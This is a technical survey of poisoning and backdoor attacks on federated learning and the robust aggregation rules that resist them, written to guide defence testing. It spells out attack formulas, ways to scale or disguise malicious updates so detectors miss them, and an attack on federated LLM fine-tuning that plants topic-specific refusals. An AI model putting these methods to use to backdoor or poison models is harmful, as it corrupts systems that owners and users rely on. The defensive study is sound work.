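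$$i_\star = \arg\max_i \left| \sum_t v^\top g_i^t \right|$$

In the mimic attack, all malicious clients copy one honest client's update. The attack targets the median, Krum and similar rules on heterogeneous data. With 5 malicious clients out of 25 and the MNIST digits sorted by label, accuracy was 37% for Krum and 64% for the median, compared with 93% for a plain average. With evenly mixed data, all of them stayed above 90%. To choose which client to copy, the attacker has to see honest updates before sending its own. If it can't, it could copy an honest update from a device it owns, though it would have fewer targets to choose from.

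### Attacks that search for the largest push

ALIE and IPM use a fixed formula for the size of the push. Fang and colleagues turned that choice into an optimisation problem. Let $s$ hold a +1 for each parameter that honest training would increase in this round and a −1 for each that it would decrease. The attacker tries to move the new global model as far as possible against $s$:

$$\max\ s^\top (w - w')$$

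Here $w$ is the global model without the attack and $w'$ is the global model with it. The solution depends on the aggregation rule, so the attacker must know or guess the rule.

For Krum, the malicious model is the current global model minus $\lambda s$. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and halves it until Krum would select the result. The other malicious clients send near-copies of this model to make Krum more likely to select it. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, Krum compares each model with its 78 nearest neighbours, and 19 of the malicious model's neighbours are these copies. On MNIST, the attack raised the neural network's error from 11% to 77% when the attacker saw all honest models, and to 75% when it saw only the models of the clients it controlled. Label flipping had no effect on Krum in the same experiment.

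For trimmed mean and the median, the attacker sends values just beyond the honest extreme on the wrong side. If it cannot see the honest values, it estimates their mean and standard deviation from its own clients and goes three to four standard deviations out. The attack works even though trimming removes all these values. Suppose the server drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest of 100 values, and the 20 highest are all malicious. The server then keeps the 20 highest honest values but drops the 20 lowest. If honest values are normally distributed, the trimmed mean moves by about 0.42 standard deviations. ALIE would move it by only about 0.1, because Baruch and colleagues designed it for a different trimmed mean, which keeps the values nearest the median.

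Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, removed the need to know the rule. Many defences reject updates that lie far from the others, so their attacker pushes as far as it can without becoming an outlier. In MinMax, it looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

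$$\max_i \lVert g_{mal} - g_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert, \qquad g_{mal} = \mu + \gamma p$$

MinSum limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \lVert g_{mal} - g_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

The attacker finds $\gamma$ by trial and error, raising or lowering it in ever smaller steps. If the attacker can't see honest updates, it uses the updates its own clients would have sent if they were honest.

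In the idealised model used above for Krum, both limits let the attacker move every parameter by about one standard deviation, three times as far as ALIE allows with 12 attackers among 50. Unlike ALIE's limit, they do not depend on the number of attackers.

The direction $p$ can be the reversed mean scaled to length one ($-\mu/\lVert\mu\rVert$), the reversed signs of the mean ($-\mathrm{sign}(\mu)$), or the negative standard deviation ($-\sigma$). Against Krum, the reversed mean reduced accuracy on Purchase to the level of random guessing but *increased* it on MNIST. A tester who tries only one direction may therefore mistake a poorly chosen direction for a good defence.

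An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can test malicious updates against it directly instead of using a distance limit, for instance by raising $\gamma$ for as long as Krum still selects the malicious update. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious and no access to honest updates, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that these tailored attacks lowered accuracy by 45.6 points, compared with 44.5 for the versions designed without knowledge of the rule, 30.0 for ALIE and 11.8 for Fang's attack. The last figure may understate the strength of Fang's attack, because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe it as starting from the honest mean. The original starts from the current global model, and Fang and colleagues found that a starting point similar to the honest mean made the attack weaker.

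### One attack, several names

The same attack appears under different names, and two papers that use the same name may have used different settings.

| Attack | Other names | Settings a paper should state |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | | How labels change; targeted or not |
| Sign flipping | Bit flipping | $\lambda$ |
| ALIE | LIE, "little" | $z$, and the formula behind it |
| Inner product manipulation | IPM, "empire" | $\epsilon$ |
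| Fang | Stat-Opt; "Trim" for the trimmed-mean version | Rule it targets; what the attacker sees |
| MinMax, MinSum and the tailored versions | Dyn-Opt | Direction $p$; rule, if tailored |

The names "Stat-Opt" and "Dyn-Opt" come from Khan and colleagues, who use the first for Fang's attack, which has a fixed direction, and the second for attacks whose direction depends on the data. They describe "Dyn-Opt" as a general method for finding the largest push that gets past a known rule, so a result under that name may not come from MinMax.

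### A minimum set

No single attack is strongest against every defence, and a credible test of resistance to untargeted poisoning needs at least these:

1. Label flipping, because it is the only attack here that is open to someone who can corrupt a device's data but not its software.
2. IPM at two strengths. A small $\epsilon$, such as 0.1, tests rules that select updates by distance. An $\epsilon$ well above $(n-m)/m$ should wreck the plain average, which confirms that the attack code works.
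3. ALIE, because a strict filter may reject larger pushes and still let this one through.
4. MinMax in all three directions, because it makes the largest push available to an attacker who does not know the rule.
5. An attack fitted to the defence. For trimmed mean, the median and Krum, the tester can use Fang's attack or the tailored versions by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. For a defence with its own logic, such as FLDetector, which scores clients for suspicious behaviour, the tester will have to write one.
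6. Mimic, if the clients' data is heterogeneous.

The crude version of IPM is worth including alongside the subtle attacks because elaborate defences can fail against crude ones. Fang and colleagues proposed a defence that scores each update by how much the model worsens when the server includes it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr argue that enormous updates defeat it. If the underlying robust rule already discards all the enormous updates, including or excluding any one of them makes almost no difference, so malicious and honest updates get nearly equal scores. The defence must still accept some updates, and a few enormous ones are enough to corrupt the model.

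The tester can leave out Gaussian noise. Sign flipping can also be left out because the large IPM setting covers it, as can MinSum because it is close to MinMax. The attacks on the list compute each round's updates separately, except for Mimic, which uses earlier rounds to choose its target. If the threat model assumes that attackers take part in most rounds, the tester should add PoisonedFL or the non-collusive XFED of Mouri and colleagues, which use past changes in the global model to set the size of their malicious updates. The tester should report a defence's accuracy under the most damaging attack in the set, since a real attacker would not pick one at random.

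## Choosing backdoor and other targeted attacks

Measuring accuracy reveals the damage from an untargeted attack, but detecting a backdoor requires testing the model on inputs that contain the trigger. The result of this test depends heavily on the trigger, when the attacker takes part, and what data the honest clients hold.

### How an attacker trains a backdoor

The simplest trigger is a small patch of pixels. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) writes a patched image as

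$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\Delta$ is the pattern, and the mask $m$ is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere. The attacker gives patched images the target label and mixes them with correctly labelled ones. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, put 5 patched images in each batch of 64. They concentrated, however, on semantic backdoors, which use natural features such as a car's green paint. For these they used 20 poisoned images per batch.

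From the clean images, the model learns to change its prediction only when the trigger is present. Dai and Li (2023) found in *Chameleon* that putting more poisoned images in each batch made a backdoor less accurate and shorter-lived, because the model overfitted to those images.

Clean accuracy does not reveal a backdoor because the attacker also trains for clean accuracy, and an ordinary test set contains few or no triggers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found only 30 green cars in CIFAR-10. If a test set had 30 green cars among 50,000 images, misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. They also planted ten backdoors at once in a next-word prediction model. Each backdoor worked at least 90% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by less than 1%.

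### Model replacement

An attacker who simply sends the model it trained on poisoned data achieves little, because averaging cancels most of its contribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' solution was to scale the update up in advance. Let $N$ be the number of participants in the whole system, $n$ the number the server selects in a round, and $\eta$ the server learning rate. Their server computes

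$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

The attacker wants the new global model to equal its backdoored model $X$. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the malicious update gives

$$\Delta_{mal} = \frac{N}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\Delta_i \;\approx\; \frac{N}{\eta}(X - w_t)$$

The approximation holds near convergence, when honest updates mostly cancel out. An attacker who doesn't know $N$ or $\eta$ can raise the factor a little each round and check whether the backdoor has appeared.

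The factor $N/\eta$ is easy to misapply. If the server takes a plain average, $\eta = N/n$ and the factor is $n$, the number of clients in the round. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, $N$ was 100, $\eta$ was 1 and the server selected ten clients. The factor was therefore 100, because the server moved the model only a tenth of the way towards the clients' average. A tester who uses 100 in a system that takes a plain average of ten clients will overshoot tenfold.

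One attacker in one round brought backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, after which it gradually declined. Poisoned data without scaling failed completely in a single round. When attackers could return, controlling 1% of the CIFAR-10 clients with model replacement worked as well as controlling 20% with poisoned data alone. In the next-word task, 8 participants out of 80,000 were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy. (The paper gives two figures for how many data poisoning would need: 400 participants in the introduction, and 2.5%, or 2,000, in the results.)

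A scaled update is conspicuously large, and the attacker has two ways to hide it. If the server checks only size and accepts updates up to $S$, the attacker scales by $S/\lVert X - w_t\rVert$. If the server uses a more elaborate detector, the attacker adds a penalty for looking abnormal to its training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{class} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{ano}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{class}$ measures errors on the clean and poisoned data, and $\mathcal{L}_{ano}$ measures how anomalous the model would appear to the detector. The attacker doesn't need to scale its model against Krum, because Krum selects a single client's model as the new global model.

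### Are norm clipping and weak noise enough?

Norm clipping, also called norm-bounding, directly counters model replacement. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues argued in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that it largely solves the problem. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, selected 30 clients per round and tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of those 7s. Even without a defence, the attack weakened when attackers made up less than 1% of clients.

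Sun and colleagues told the attacker the size limit $M$ on updates. The attacker trained a backdoored model within $M/\beta$ of the global one, where $\beta$ is the scaling factor, so that the scaled update stayed within the limit. With 30 equally weighted clients and a limit of 3, one attacker could move the global model by at most 0.1 per round. That limit stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, since in most rounds 90% of honest updates were smaller than 2. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the backdoor on its own, but adding a little Gaussian noise weakened the backdoor further.

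Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) introduced edge-case backdoors in *Attack of the Tails*. These backdoors target inputs that honest clients hardly ever have, so honest training rarely corrects them. An edge-case set contains only inputs whose probability under the normal data distribution is at most some small $p$. For CIFAR-10, they collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them "truck". For a tweet sentiment classifier, they took positive tweets about the Greek director Yorgos Lanthimos and labelled them negative.

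The attacker took part once every ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who could only poison data got past norm clipping and a geometric median, but not past Krum or Multi-Krum. An attacker who also controlled the training kept its model within a small distance of the global model and, with careful tuning, got past every defence tested. Krum even strengthened this attack, because it could ignore honest updates and accept the backdoored model.

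These results conflict less than the two titles suggest. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the rare images with correct labels, as Sun and colleagues had done, the attack weakened on all five tasks. It was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the images. Wang and colleagues also found that adding noise could stop the backdoor but also lowered ordinary accuracy.

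Later measurements suggest that the effectiveness of these defences depends heavily on the task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), limiting the size of updates (clipping) cut backdoor accuracy from 90% to 26% on CIFAR-10, but left it at 60% to 70% for next-word prediction on Reddit posts. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, tested clipping with weak noise against four attackers using a patch trigger. The attack success rate was 0.4% on MNIST but 71% on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues had tested only handwritten digits, which may be the easiest case. Clipping is a good defence against replacement in a single round because it limits the effect of any one update, but the evidence doesn't support clipping and weak noise as a general defence against attackers who return for many rounds.

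Wang and colleagues also proved that a model vulnerable to adversarial examples is vulnerable to backdoors. The proof looks for a change to one layer's weights that leaves the layer's output on normal inputs alone but affects edge-case inputs as an adversarial alteration would. This is a system of linear equations, and its smallest solution satisfies

$$\lVert W - W'\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{|D_{edge}|}}{\rho}$$

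where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the adversarial alteration, $|D_{edge}|$ is the number of edge-case inputs and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the layer's activation matrix. The theorem needs a strong assumption: the layer must have at least as many units as there are examples, normal and edge-case together. For the CIFAR-10 training set that means more than 50,000 units. The theorem also shows only that backdoored weights exist, and one client among many may be unable to steer training towards them.

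### Making a backdoor last

Honest clients keep training after the attacker leaves, and their updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda et al., 2022) tries to avoid this by placing the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change. Most of the magnitude of an honest gradient is in a small number of parameters. To estimate which ones, the attacker finds the $k$% of parameters that changed most in the last global model update, then sets its own gradient to zero on them. A $k$ of around 1 is enough.

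*Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning* measures a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack for which it still works more than half the time. In a next-word model trained on Reddit posts with norm clipping, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and Neurotoxin lasted 67. When the trigger was a single common word, they lasted 32 and 122 rounds. Weak noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan more, from 70 rounds to 41, compared with 17 to 13 for the ordinary backdoor. The noise affects all parameters equally, including those that honest clients' updates barely change, which is where Neurotoxin places its backdoor.

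Dai and Li studied the images instead of the parameters. Suppose the attacker labels cars in front of striped walls as birds. Honest clients have similar images of other cars labeled "car", and training on these gradually removes the backdoor. The honest clients' images of real birds help preserve it. Dai and Li confirmed this by removing each group from the honest data after the attack. The backdoor lasted much longer without the other cars and faded sooner without the birds.

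Their attack, Chameleon, trains in two stages. It first trains the part of the network that turns an image into an internal representation, using contrastive learning, which pulls images with the same label together and pushes the rest apart. The poisoned cars end up close to the birds and far from the other cars. The attacker then freezes that part and trains only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Dai and Li made a model call bicycles on black backgrounds castles. With one malicious client in each of 150 rounds, they measured these lifespans:

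| Defence | Chameleon | Neurotoxin | Ordinary backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 661 | 112 | 133 |
| Norm clipping and Krum | 72 | 53 | 57 |
| Norm clipping and FLAME | 102 | 30 | 17 |

Neurotoxin did worse than the ordinary backdoor in two of the three rows, so its advantage on Reddit posts does not carry over to every task. Chameleon's lead also depends on the setting. With more heterogeneous data ($\alpha = 0.5$ instead of 0.9) and norm clipping alone, Chameleon's backdoor lasted 261 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 230.

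### Triggers that the attacker optimises

A fixed patch has nothing to do with the target class, so the model has to learn an association that conflicts with everything else it knows. *SPA* (2025) gives this as a reason why such backdoors fade. The alternative is to design the trigger around the model. The attacker receives the current global model $f_w$ and searches for the pattern that most reliably produces the target label $y^*$:

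$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell\big(f_w((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\ y^*\big)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's error when the target label is treated as correct. According to *FedBAP* (2025), A3FL also optimises the trigger to survive even if the global model is trained to unlearn it. IBA is another widely used attack with an optimised trigger.

These attacks are much harder to stop. *BackDFL* (2026) tested them in decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange models directly without a server. IBA reached a success rate of at least 50% in 75% of the combinations of defence, dataset and data split, compared with 35% for A3FL and 21% for Neurotoxin. IBA's success rate on CIFAR-10 exceeded 67% against every defence, but on traffic signs with evenly mixed data, six defences held it below 10%. In *Defending the Edge* (2025), A3FL succeeded 92% of the time against a plain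 average and against two published defences, DeepSight and RLR. The paper's own new defence cut this to 1%.

However, a trigger optimised against a model may fool it without any poisoning, in which case it is an adversarial example that no aggregation rule could have prevented. *BackDFL* attributes IBA's success on CIFAR-10 to a weakness of the trained model that the trigger exploits under any aggregation rule. A tester should therefore also optimise a trigger against a model trained without attackers, and count only the success above that baseline as the effect of poisoning.

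### Splitting the trigger among attackers

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distributed backdoor attack, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger and the attacker later uses the whole trigger to activate the backdoor. In the image experiments, the trigger was four short bars, one for each of four malicious clients. Xie, Huang and colleagues reported that the distributed attack worked better than a single attacker with the full trigger. DBA has since become a standard test for defences.

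Lian and colleagues noticed that the comparison changes two things at once, because the split attack also has four attackers instead of one. They added a case in which four attackers all use the full trigger, and completed 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. They also reproduced DBA's own setting, in which each attacker sends one scaled update. After 100 further rounds of honest training, the split trigger was 8.5 points ahead of one attacker who struck once. Four attackers with the full trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker, and one attacker who struck four times came within 6.1 points of those four.

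Splitting the trigger helped when the pieces were far apart. On CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds, the split trigger scored 16.6 points higher than the full one when the bars were in the four corners of the image, but 9.6 points lower when they were close together, as in the original. These layout tests were exploratory, with five runs per setting.

The split attack also makes the model respond more strongly to single pieces of the trigger. In the typical split-trained model, a single piece worked 86% as well as the whole trigger, compared with 19% when every attacker had used the full trigger. A defence could in principle stop the full trigger from working but leave a piece working. Lian and colleagues found that none of the 15 papers they checked had tested for this, though it did not happen in their own repair experiments.

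### Settings that decide the result

An attack in a single round mostly tests whether the server limits the size of updates. In the phone keyboard example, the server takes a plain average over 6,500 phones, so an attacker must scale its update by 6,500 to replace the model completely, and any enforced limit would stop it. Repeated attacks test whether small changes accumulate over many rounds. In the example with ten hospitals, the malicious one takes part in every round and can insert a backdoor slowly without scaling its updates.

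Many experiments place the attackers in chosen rounds instead of sampling them. Sun and colleagues found that one attacker at regular intervals was only slightly more effective than the same number sampled at random. The choice matters more when attackers have to act together. DBA's repeated attack put all four attackers in every round. If four of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, all four appear together about once in 18,700 rounds. According to Lian and colleagues, *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, attributes DBA's weakness under random sampling to the attackers no longer participating in the same rounds.

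The timing of an attack affects whether its backdoor lasts, because early training changes the model a great deal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that next-word backdoors planted in the first rounds soon vanished, while those planted after round 1,000 of a 10,000-round run tended to stay. Dai and Li started most of their attacks at round 1,800, and Lian and colleagues started from an already trained model. Such results apply to attacks that begin at a favorable time for the attacker.

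The choice of backdoor can make a defence look strong or weak. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of size 53 to make a model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The rarer target "palatable" needed 90, while the rarer trigger "pasta from Astoria tastes" needed only 27. A defence that limits updates to size 40 would therefore restrict the first two backdoors but not the third. Honest clients' training settings also affect the results. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that raising these clients' momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 lowered the peak success of the IBA attack by about 4 points, but lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 18.

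A tester should first run model replacement against plain averaging to confirm that the attack code works. The main test should be a repeated attack that stays within the server's limit on update size, run once with an edge-case backdoor and once with an optimised trigger. In at least one run, honest clients should hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs. The tester should add Neurotoxin and Chameleon if training continues after the attackers leave. A tester who uses DBA should also run the attack with the same attackers using the full trigger.

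### Poisoning the fine-tuning of language models

Clients can also use federated learning to fine-tune an existing large language model. They often train only LoRA weights, a small set of additional parameters, and leave the original model frozen. In this setting, an attacker can damage the model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) uses that training against the user. Malicious clients train on examples in which the model refuses to discuss a chosen topic, and after aggregation the global model refuses too. In the experiments, 1% to 20% of clients were malicious, using both poisoned data and altered updates, and refusals increased with the percentage of malicious clients. With safety training on the clients and no attackers, the model scored 95 on MD-Judge, an automatic judge of harmful answers. When 20% of clients were malicious,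 safety and helpfulness both began to fall, partly because the attackers had displaced honest clients' safety examples and ordinary instructions.

A safety score is poor at detecting this attack for the same reason that clean accuracy is poor at detecting backdoors. Refusing a harmless question doesn't lower the score, so a model can score well while refusing every question about one religion or one illness. A tester needs to compare refusal rates on harmless questions across topics.

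A model can also become less safe without an attacker. *FedDetox* (2026) considers clients who do not know that their chat logs or web text contain hate speech or dangerous instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate this text, which makes harmful answers more likely, and aggregation spreads the effect to every client. The paper proposes cleaning the data on each device before training. This suits careless clients and is compatible with secure aggregation, but a malicious client can skip it.

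*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) instead investigates whether the server can recognise malicious clients from their LoRA updates alone, arguing that existing defences are often unstable with the large updates of language models. This could catch a client that skips the cleaning, but the server must see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

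## Aggregation rules that tolerate malicious updates

A server that sees each client's update can replace the average with a rule that a few malicious updates cannot control. Changing the weights in the average is not enough. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that with any fixed non-zero weights, one attacker who knows the other updates can set the result to any value.

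As before, a round has $n$ clients, of which $m$ are malicious, and the model has $d$ parameters. Most of the rules below require the server to assume a value for $m$ in advance.

### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median sets each parameter to the middle of the $n$ values that the clients sent for it. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $m$ highest and $m$ lowest values for each parameter and averages the remaining $n-2m$. Both tolerate any number of attackers below half of the clients. No rule can tolerate half or more, because the server could not tell which half was honest.

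These rules work well when all honest clients draw their data from one distribution. If a share $\delta$ of clients is malicious and each client has $N$ examples, the trimmed mean leaves an error of order

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, according to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). The median adds a term of order $1/N$ but needs weaker assumptions. With a hundred times more data per client, honest updates differ a tenth as much, and so does the room they leave for an attacker. Heterogeneous clients break this pattern, because their updates still differ however much data they have.

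### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum compares whole updates and selects one of them. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two attackers can defeat a simpler rule, which selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One attacker sends an enormous update, which drags the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The other sends that average, which has the smallest total squared distance, so the server selects it.

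Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates. It gives each update $g_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i} \lVert g_i - g_j\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $n-m-2$ other updates closest to $g_i$, and returns the update with the lowest score. The proof requires $2m+2<n$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes the rule slightly so that it tolerates any $m$ below half. Krum has to compare every pair of updates, which means 45 comparisons for ten hospitals but 21 million for a round of 6,500 phones.

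Krum also wastes every client's update except one. Multi-Krum averages the $q$ updates with the lowest scores, where $q$ can be as large as $n-m$. Blanchard and colleagues analysed a slower version, which runs Krum $q$ times and removes the selected update each time. They left open whether the one-pass version was safe. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is safe.

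An aggregation rule that compares updates by total distance can miss a large change to a single parameter. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of $d$ parameters, with standard deviation $\sigma$. An attacker can submit the honest mean with one parameter shifted by $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, and this update will be no further from an honest update than honest updates are from each other. With a million parameters, the shift is 1,000 standard deviations.

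Bulyan closes this gap by combining Krum with trimming. It runs Krum $n-2m$ times, each time moving the selected update to a shortlist. For each parameter, it then averages the $n-4m$ values closest to the shortlist's median. It needs at least $4m+3$ clients, so fewer than a quarter can be malicious. The server can reuse the distances between updates, so for a large model Bulyan needs little more computation than Krum.

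### Geometric median and centred clipping

The geometric median is the point $v$ with the smallest total distance to the updates:

$$\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v - g_i\rVert$$

Because the distances are not squared, a remote update influences $v$ no more than a nearby one, and a minority of attackers cannot outweigh the honest majority. No formula gives the solution directly, so robust federated averaging (RFA) approximates it by repeatedly taking a weighted average, each time giving less weight to updates far from the current estimate.

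Centred clipping starts from a guess $v$, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far each client can move it:

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

With centred clipping, no client can shift the result by more than $\tau/n$, where $\tau$ is the clipping radius and $n$ is the number of clients. The right radius depends on how much honest updates differ, which the server doesn't know. Karimireddy and colleagues set the radius by a fixed rule in their experiments. They recommended centred clipping in practice, although its proof covers only up to 10% malicious clients.

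They combined it with client momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

$$u_i^t = \beta u_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)g_i^t$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, client momentum averages roughly the last ten gradients from each client. This cancels much of the random noise, so attackers have less variation to hide in. But clients have to take part regularly. A phone in Google's Japanese keyboard training contributed about twice in 3,000 rounds, so it would have almost nothing to average. The method therefore suits institutions much better than phones.

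The table shows the largest number of attackers that each rule's proof covers, and how the server's computation grows with the number of clients and parameters. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists most of these growth rates.

| Rule | Condition | Attackers covered among 50 clients | Server's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $m < n/2$ | 24 | $nd$ |
| Trimmed mean | $m < n/2$ | 24 | $nd\log n$ |
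| Krum and one-pass Multi-Krum, original scoring | $2m+2 < n$ | 23 | $n^2d$ |
| Bulyan | $4m+3 \le n$ | 11 | about $n^2d$ |
| Geometric median | $m < n/2$ | 24 | $nd$ per step |
| Centred clipping | $m \le n/10$ | 5 | $nd$ |

A rule can badly damage a model well before it reaches these limits, and it can keep working beyond them.

### A round with seven clients

Suppose the model has one parameter. Five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, which have a mean of 1.36. The server assumes there are two attackers. The table shows the result when both attackers send −20 and when both send 0.7.

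| Rule | Both send −20 | Both send 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −4.74 | 1.17 |
| Median, trimmed mean, geometric median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Krum | 0.90 (tied with 1.0) | 0.80 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging five updates | 1.36 | 0.82 |
| Centred clipping from $v=1$ with $\tau=1$ | 0.83 | 1.03 |

In the first attack, the values in order are −20, −20, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0. The median is the fourth, 0.9. The trimmed mean drops two values at each end and averages 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which also gives 0.9. Multi-Krum does best because both attackers score worse than the honest outlier, so it keeps exactly the five honest updates. Bulyan cannot be used here because it needs 11 clients to tolerate two attackers.

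In the second attack, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. The update 0.8 has neighbours at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, each 0.1 away, so its score is $3\times0.01=0.03$. Each malicious update scores 0.05, and 0.9 and 1.0 each score 0.06. Krum picks the update with the lowest score, 0.8, which is honest but 0.56 below the honest mean.

Every robust rule in the table now does worse than the plain mean. The median, trimmed mean and Krum remove the influence of the client that sent 3.0, which could be a hospital with unusual patients. The attackers barely move the plain mean, because its error is their share of the clients times their distance from the honest mean, or $\frac{2}{7}\times0.66=0.19$. The plain mean would do worse than the median only if both attackers sent values below −0.25, but its error then grows without limit as those values fall.

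*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same thing happens more generally. It considers attackers who relabel training examples, for example by marking spam as legitimate email, but otherwise train normally. This limits how far a poisoned gradient can lie from the honest ones. When the honest clients' data differ enough from one another, the plain mean has a smaller error bound than the robust rules, and no method can improve on the order of that error, whatever the share of poisoned clients. The proof doesn't apply to attackers who forge updates, because they can send any value, such as −20.

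*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) also compares the two kinds of attack and concludes that arbitrary updates harm generalisation (performance on new data) more than poisoned data does. This partly supports the conjecture by Avent and colleagues that model poisoning is provably stronger.

### What the guarantees cover

Allouah and colleagues introduced a common measure for these rules in *Fixing by Mixing*. Let $\bar g$ be the mean of the honest updates. A rule $F$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if

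$$\lVert F(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g\rVert^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert g_i-\bar g\rVert^2$$

for any updates and whichever $n-m$ clients are honest. The error can therefore be large only when honest clients differ a lot.

No rule can have a coefficient below $m/(n-2m)$. Suppose $n=7$ and $m=2$, and five clients send 0 while two send 1. If the five are honest, their updates are identical, so the rule must return 0. If instead the two that sent 1 are honest, along with three of the others, the honest mean is 0.4 and the average squared distance from it is 0.24. The rule still returns 0 because it receives the same updates, so its squared error is 0.16, and the ratio $0.16/0.24 = 2/3$ equals $m/(n-2m)$.

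In the worked example, the honest updates have an average squared distance of 0.68 from their mean. Even a rule with the best possible coefficient could be off by $\sqrt{0.68\times2/3}$, or 0.67. All the robust results in the table have smaller errors than this.

The trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of attackers, as long as that share stays well below half. The coefficients for the median, the geometric median and Krum do not shrink to zero, because the results of these rules can differ from the mean even when there are no attackers. For example, the median of the five honest values is 1.0, while their mean is 1.36.

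Bareilles and colleagues calculated tighter limits on the coefficients of Krum and Multi-Krum. With 50 clients and five attackers, their formulas give Krum a coefficient between 1.1 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum one between 0.5 and 2.6 when it averages 45 updates. The minimum for any rule is 0.125. Because the ranges overlap, the theory does not yet prove that Multi-Krum is better, although it usually performs better in experiments.

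The coefficient limits only the distance from the honest mean, so the model can still move in the wrong direction, as it does under a successful inner product manipulation attack. Blanchard and colleagues did require the right direction in their analysis of Krum, but their proof applies only while the true gradient $g$ is long enough:

$$\lVert g\rVert > \eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

Here $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise in one client's gradient, and $\eta$ depends on $n$ and $m$. With 50 clients and 12 attackers, the formula gives $\eta=23.6$, so the guarantee requires a gradient about 24 times as large as the noise. Larger batches help, but using 100 times as many examples reduces the noise only tenfold. As training approaches a flat region of the loss, the gradient shrinks until the guarantee no longer holds. That region may not contain a good model, because it could surround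 a saddle point, where the loss is flat but still falls in some directions. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) is about attackers who exploit such points.

The number of parameters also matters, although it does not appear in $\kappa$. If each of $d$ parameters varies by $\sigma$, the squared distances add up to $d\sigma^2$, and the error the guarantee allows grows with $\sqrt{d}$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that, under its assumptions about how honest gradients vary, the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can have an error $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable, or 1,000 times for a million parameters. Spectral methods, which look for directions of unusual variation in the updates, can reduce this dependence. But Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the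 spectral methods proposed for heterogeneous data take time of order $d^2$ or more, which is impractical for large models.

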